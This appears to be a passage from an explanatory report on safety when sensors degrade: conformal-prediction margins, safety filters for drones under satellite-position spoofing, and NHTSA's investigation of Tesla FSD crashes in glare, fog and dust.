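In one simulation, a tenth-scale racing car drove in a corridor 1.5 m wide while a network estimated its position from noisy lidar. At a failure probability of 25%, the filter's margin was 0.34 m on each side. The car stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs of 30 seconds, compared with 16 when the filter had no margin. The margin takes up nearly half the corridor, and one above 0.75 m would leave the car no room to drive.

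The guarantee is much weaker than the 93%, because it covers only one control interval. Over *m* intervals, the guaranteed probability falls to (1 − f)^*m*. The published settings imply intervals of about a hundredth of a second, so this probability drops below 6% within a tenth of a second. Guaranteeing 95% for a whole run this way would take tens of thousands of calibration readings at every grid point. The method's good results in simulation are therefore better evidence for it than its theorem is.

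### When the sensor changes after calibration

Conformal prediction relies on new errors resembling those in the calibration data, and degradation breaks that assumption. For the distance sensor from the first section, a 95% margin calibrated in clear air is about 2 m, but in fog that margin covers only about a quarter of the readings.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a correction that gives more weight to calibration readings that resemble present conditions. It restores the guarantee if the engineer knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and if the relation between input and true state hasn't changed. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the weights are hard to compute in practice for inputs as complex as camera images. The correction also can't restore the guarantee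 in fog if the calibration data contain no foggy readings.

Adaptive conformal prediction widens the margin after errors turn out larger than expected. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines it with barrier functions. The method suits forecasts, because a car that predicts where a cyclist will be in a second can check the prediction a second later. It is harder to apply to estimates of the present state, because a car with a foggy sensor may never get the true distance to compare with its estimate.

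A single worst-case margin also makes a machine too cautious wherever its sensors work well. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses separate error bounds for different regions of the state space, and *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) lets the margin vary with the state for the same reason. But changing the margin changes where the machine goes and therefore what it sees. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this shift alone can invalidate the guarantee.

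### Small drones with bad satellite positions

Both kinds of filter described so far are based on the assumption that overriding the controller improves safety. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests this assumption on simulated delivery drones. In each episode, about 65 drones fly along routes that cross and merge. Every second, a learned controller on each drone decides whether to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. Speeds must stay between 7.5 and 36 m/s, so the drones cannot stop. Each drone determines its position by satellite and broadcasts it to the others.

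The reported state is a mixture of the true state and a false one:

reported = (1 − R) × true + R × false

An imaginary adversary chooses the false position and speed to hide danger. The position can be off by up to 60 m along each axis, and the speed by up to 2 m/s. *R* ranges from 0, for clean signals, to 1.

Zongo and Wei compared two filters. Both first work out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reports, given an assumed limit on *R*. With a limit of 0.7, they move each drone in a pair 42 m towards the other along each axis. The *action filter* then applies a barrier function to this situation and replaces any action that fails the condition. The *observation filter* instead gives this situation to the learned controller as its input and carries out whatever action it outputs.

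With the action filter, the drones came too close about as often as before, even though an action that met the barrier condition was nearly always available. Zongo and Wei explain that the condition covers only the next second, and that enforcing it can disrupt the sequences of speed changes the controller has learned.

The observation filter worked much better. The table shows the number of near mid-air collisions per episode, with the assumed limit at 0.7. A near mid-air collision means that two drones passed within 100 m of each other.

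| Degradation *R* | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average smallest separation also rose from 250 m to 375 m. But with clean signals, near-collisions rose from 2 to about 8 in 100 episodes. With so few near-collisions, the difference could be chance, though the same thing happened with a limit of 1. If these figures are accurate, leaving the filter on all the time would do more harm than good when fewer than about a quarter of episodes had signals degraded at 0.25 and the rest had clean signals. Switching it on only when a monitor reports bad signals might avoid this, but Zongo and Wei did not test that.

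They also did not compare the filter with a controller trained to withstand false positions. The closest evidence comes from a companion study, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026), which trained drones against an adversary that replaced a given share of the observations with harmful ones. Near-collisions stayed close to zero until about 35% of observations were replaced, compared with 25% for ordinary training. When 95% were replaced, there were roughly 5 near-collisions per episode, compared with 18 for ordinary training. Robust training did not noticeably reduce safety when signals were clean.

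These figures don't show which method is better, because the results depend heavily on how the faults are simulated. Under the heaviest faults, the ordinarily trained drones had about 18 near-collisions per episode in one study and 0.67 in the other. The methods could also work together, as Zongo and Wei suggest. Robust training teaches the controller to act much the same despite a false report, while the filter makes it react to a danger that the report may not show.

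The filter makes drones slow down earlier and more often, which can lengthen flights and let fewer drones through. Zongo and Wei mention these effects but did not measure them. They also assume that headings stay accurate. An attacker who falsified the headings could make a head-on encounter look like a crossing and defeat the filter.

### Too much caution

Slowing down at every false alarm from the monitor in the previous section would add little travel time. If the car slows from 30 to 19 m/s for one minute in every hundred, it loses about 22 seconds each time, or less than 0.4% of its travel time. If it stops in a motorway lane instead, about ten out of eleven stops put other drivers at risk needlessly. A controller should therefore slow down at the first alarm and take more drastic action only if further readings confirm it.

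Needless stops do harm in cities too. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, analysed publicly documented incidents in which self-driving cars obstructed traffic, hindered emergency services, or caused access problems for passengers and pedestrians. These incidents show that the harm happens, but not how often. A stopped car that blocks an ambulance may cause a death that a safety record counting only the car's own crashes would miss.

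Hesitating can also be dangerous. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, reports that waiting behind another vehicle carries little risk at first but can become unsafe as the surrounding traffic changes. If a car in fog waits for a perfect view before overtaking a parked lorry, drivers behind it may lose patience and pull out despite the poor visibility.

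## What happened when camera-only driving met glare, fog and dust?

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, or FSD, also relies on handing over to a person as its fallback. This driver-assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver has to watch the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether FSD detects when its cameras can no longer see properly and warns the driver in time. This is the best-documented public example of degraded perception in cars on the road, although Tesla has kept most of the evidence confidential.

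Tesla's cars used cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began moving to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a degradation detection system at the same time and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. On 28 November 2023, a car running FSD was in a fatal crash. Tesla reported the crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the detection system the next day.

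NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 in response to four crashes. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a Model Y killed a pedestrian in one crash, and the other three involved Model 3s. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an *engineering analysis*, EA26002, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars with FSD, up from 2.4 million, whether or not they have shown a fault.

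### What the regulator found

NHTSA has counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect "common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility", or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA doesn't say how many crashes involved each failure. Engineers would want to know this because a monitor that misses glare needs better detection, while one that detects glare but alerts the driver too late may only need a different alert rule.

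NHTSA also reports crashes in which FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". It links this finding to additional crashes identified from Tesla's responses, so it may not apply to all nine. FSD failed to tolerate poor images if it never detected the vehicle ahead, and if it lost track of one it had already detected, it also failed to infer that the vehicle was probably still there.

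Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the updated detection system "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, it extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". But in March NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It planned to examine six more recent incidents, which will provide evidence about the updated system only if those cars were running it.

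NHTSA believes crashes may also have been under-reported during parts of the period. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged.

### How much warning does the driver get?

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how much time passes at each stage between a blocked view and a handover, for every kind of poor visibility that makes FSD disengage.

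| Interval | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| From when the fog or glare comes into view until the system recognises it | How quickly the detector works |
| From recognition until the decision to stay engaged or disengage | How long FSD keeps driving after recognising that it may not see well |
| From first detection until the alert | How long the driver remains uninformed |
| From the alert until FSD disengages | How long the driver has to take over |

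Suppose recognition takes 2 seconds, the alert comes 1 second later, and the driver needs another 2.5 seconds to look up and brake. At 30 m/s, the car travels 165 m in those 5.5 seconds and another 75 m while braking at 6 m/s². If the alert comes only 1 second before impact, the car still crashes at about 23 m/s, even if the driver brakes instantly.

NHTSA also asks whether FSD itself slows the car before disengaging, and how far away it can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer could use those distances to calculate a safe speed for each condition, as in the previous section. For each crash, NHTSA asks for the speed at impact and the time since the last visibility alert. A crash counts if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it, even if FSD disengaged just before impact.

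In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. A quieter alert can make sense if most alerts are false, but it is easier to miss when the danger is real. NHTSA therefore asks for the detector's numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases. It also asks about any changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and how many more detections the system missed as a result.

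Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its separate investigation into needless braking on the same day, 2 July, citing low demonstrated hazard to drivers and others. If such false alarms do little harm, Tesla has room to make its detector more sensitive, but the investigation covered unexpected slowing in general, not fog or glare specifically.

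Whether an alert works also depends on what the driver believes about the car. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions"; in another, Tesla wrote that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla states in a footnote on its website that the driver must supervise. But NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

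Tesla uses a camera inside the car to check that the driver is paying attention. According to Digital Trends, the owner's manual states that this monitoring does not activate in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. A low sun can therefore create a common-cause failure, in which it dazzles the road cameras and also makes the driver, who is the car's fallback, put on sunglasses that disable the monitor. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* reports that FSD version 15, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, extends the monitoring to more situations with hats and sunglasses but makes it less strict in driving profiles meant for higher speeds.

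### A claim about glare and an unpublished document

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to NHTSA's summary, eliminates camera degradation in glare. NHTSA asks how the capability works, which cars and software versions have it, how it performed in tests, and whether it would have helped in each crash.

If Tesla's "photon counting" means giving the network the camera's raw readings, it could reduce the effect of glare but not eliminate it. Ordinary processing compresses the range of brightness to make a picture that suits human eyes, and a network that received the raw readings could use the detail lost in that step. But strong light can drive part of a camera chip to its maximum reading, so that the sun and a car in front of it both come out white, and no later processing can separate them. Photon counting would probably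 help less with fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

The fourth question concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla gave NHTSA earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers it relevant to design changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The agency asks for related messages, meeting notes and test records, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes. The document is not public. As Playtech notes in *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical situation, so the title is not evidence that Tesla regards removing radar as a mistake.

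### The dispute over radar

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons Musk has given for using cameras alone. He said Tesla's vision became so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution.

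The first reason is plausible for a particular system, because radar can pick up misleading reflections, and a badly weighted sensor can make the system perform worse than it would without it. Better weighting could prevent that, so Musk's claim makes more sense as a claim about Tesla's radar and software at the time than about radar in general.

An average over all driving can also hide the conditions in which radar matters most. Suppose radar adds one error in every 10,000 km of clear driving and prevents one in every 100 km of blinding glare. If glare makes up less than about 1% of the distance, radar causes more errors than it prevents. Removing it would still be a mistake if the errors it caused were brief slowdowns and those it prevented were crashes.

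The comparison with people shows that vision can be enough for driving, but not that it is enough in dense fog or glare, where people crash too. Drivers can also lower a sun visor or move their heads to see past a reflection, which a fixed camera can't do. Jalopnik also questions why a car should be limited to human senses if better ones are available.

Waymo's driverless taxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so one kind of sensor can compensate for another's weaknesses. Jalopnik points out that ordinary cars already use radar for cruise control, and that automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on light vehicles from 2029, may have prevented some of the crashes. It also claims that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. This is broadly right for radar, but the fog-chamber tests showed that it understates the effect on lidar.

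Radar seems most likely to have helped in the crashes where FSD missed a vehicle ahead, because vehicles are large and metal and so reflect radio waves more strongly than pedestrians do. It still might not have helped if the vehicle was stationary, since many older radar systems ignore stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges.

### What nine crashes can and can't show

The crashes are good evidence that FSD can fail to detect ordinary glare, fog or dust, or detect it too late for the driver to act. A regulator may need little more than that to seek a repair. But the crashes don't show how often the system fails, partly because there is no crash to report when FSD recognises fog and the driver takes over safely.

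The nine crashes are best compared with the distance driven on FSD in poor visibility, which is unknown. If that distance was 10 million km, there was one crash per 1.1 million km. If it was a billion km, there was one per 111 million km. Even if the distance were known, a count of nine would leave the underlying rate uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. Dividing the 3.2 million cars by nine gives one crash per 356,000 cars, but that figure means little because some owners hardly use FSD.

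NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which will help. But it did not ask Tesla to separate the mileage by weather, and the requested data start in July 2024, seven months after the fatal crash.

Measuring the effect of removing radar would require two groups of cars that differ only in whether they use it. Tesla's current fleet doesn't contain such groups, because the company also switched radar off in older cars that had it. Comparing crashes from before and after 2021 would mix the effect of losing radar with the effects of years of software changes. Comparing Teslas with other makers' cars wouldn't isolate the effect of radar either, because the software, drivers and roads also differ.

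Differences in crash reporting make the comparison harder still. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of impact. ClubAlfa's *Guida autonoma, Tesla segnala gli incidenti mortali e poi censura quasi tutto*, summarising an analysis by Electrek, reports that Tesla accounts for 85% of these reports, or almost 4,000 crashes. A maker whose systems cover more distance will file more reports, so this share doesn't prove that Teslas crash more often. Tesla also redacts the crash description and the software version in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost nothing. Outsiders therefore can't identify Tesla's crashes in fog or compare the old detection system with the new one.

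The most useful evidence may be in Tesla's files. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the move to cameras alone, and for comparisons between versions and configurations. If Tesla drove the same foggy roads with radar on and off, the results would be much more direct evidence in the dispute than the crashes are.

### Tesla's answers

Tesla had to answer NHTSA's questions by 12 August 2026 or risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes and false alarms. Answers to the questions on time intervals, mileage and the quieter alert were still due on 12 August.

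No answers appear to be public, and they may never be. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so no public version exists. Tesla argued that releasing another submission would cause it substantial competitive harm because the material explains how FSD works in reduced visibility and includes internal analysis of its effectiveness. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents then on NHTSA's page for the case were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

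The investigation still seems to be open. A Digital Trends timeline published after 13 October 2026 includes the March upgrade but no recall or closure. Tesla has meanwhile kept changing the system under investigation. Sözcü reports Tesla's claim that a new vision network in version 15 improved the rate of safety-critical driver interventions 25-fold, but Tesla has not explained how it calculated the figure.

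Tesla has also begun to operate cars that can't fall back on warning a driver to take over. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), it started commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.
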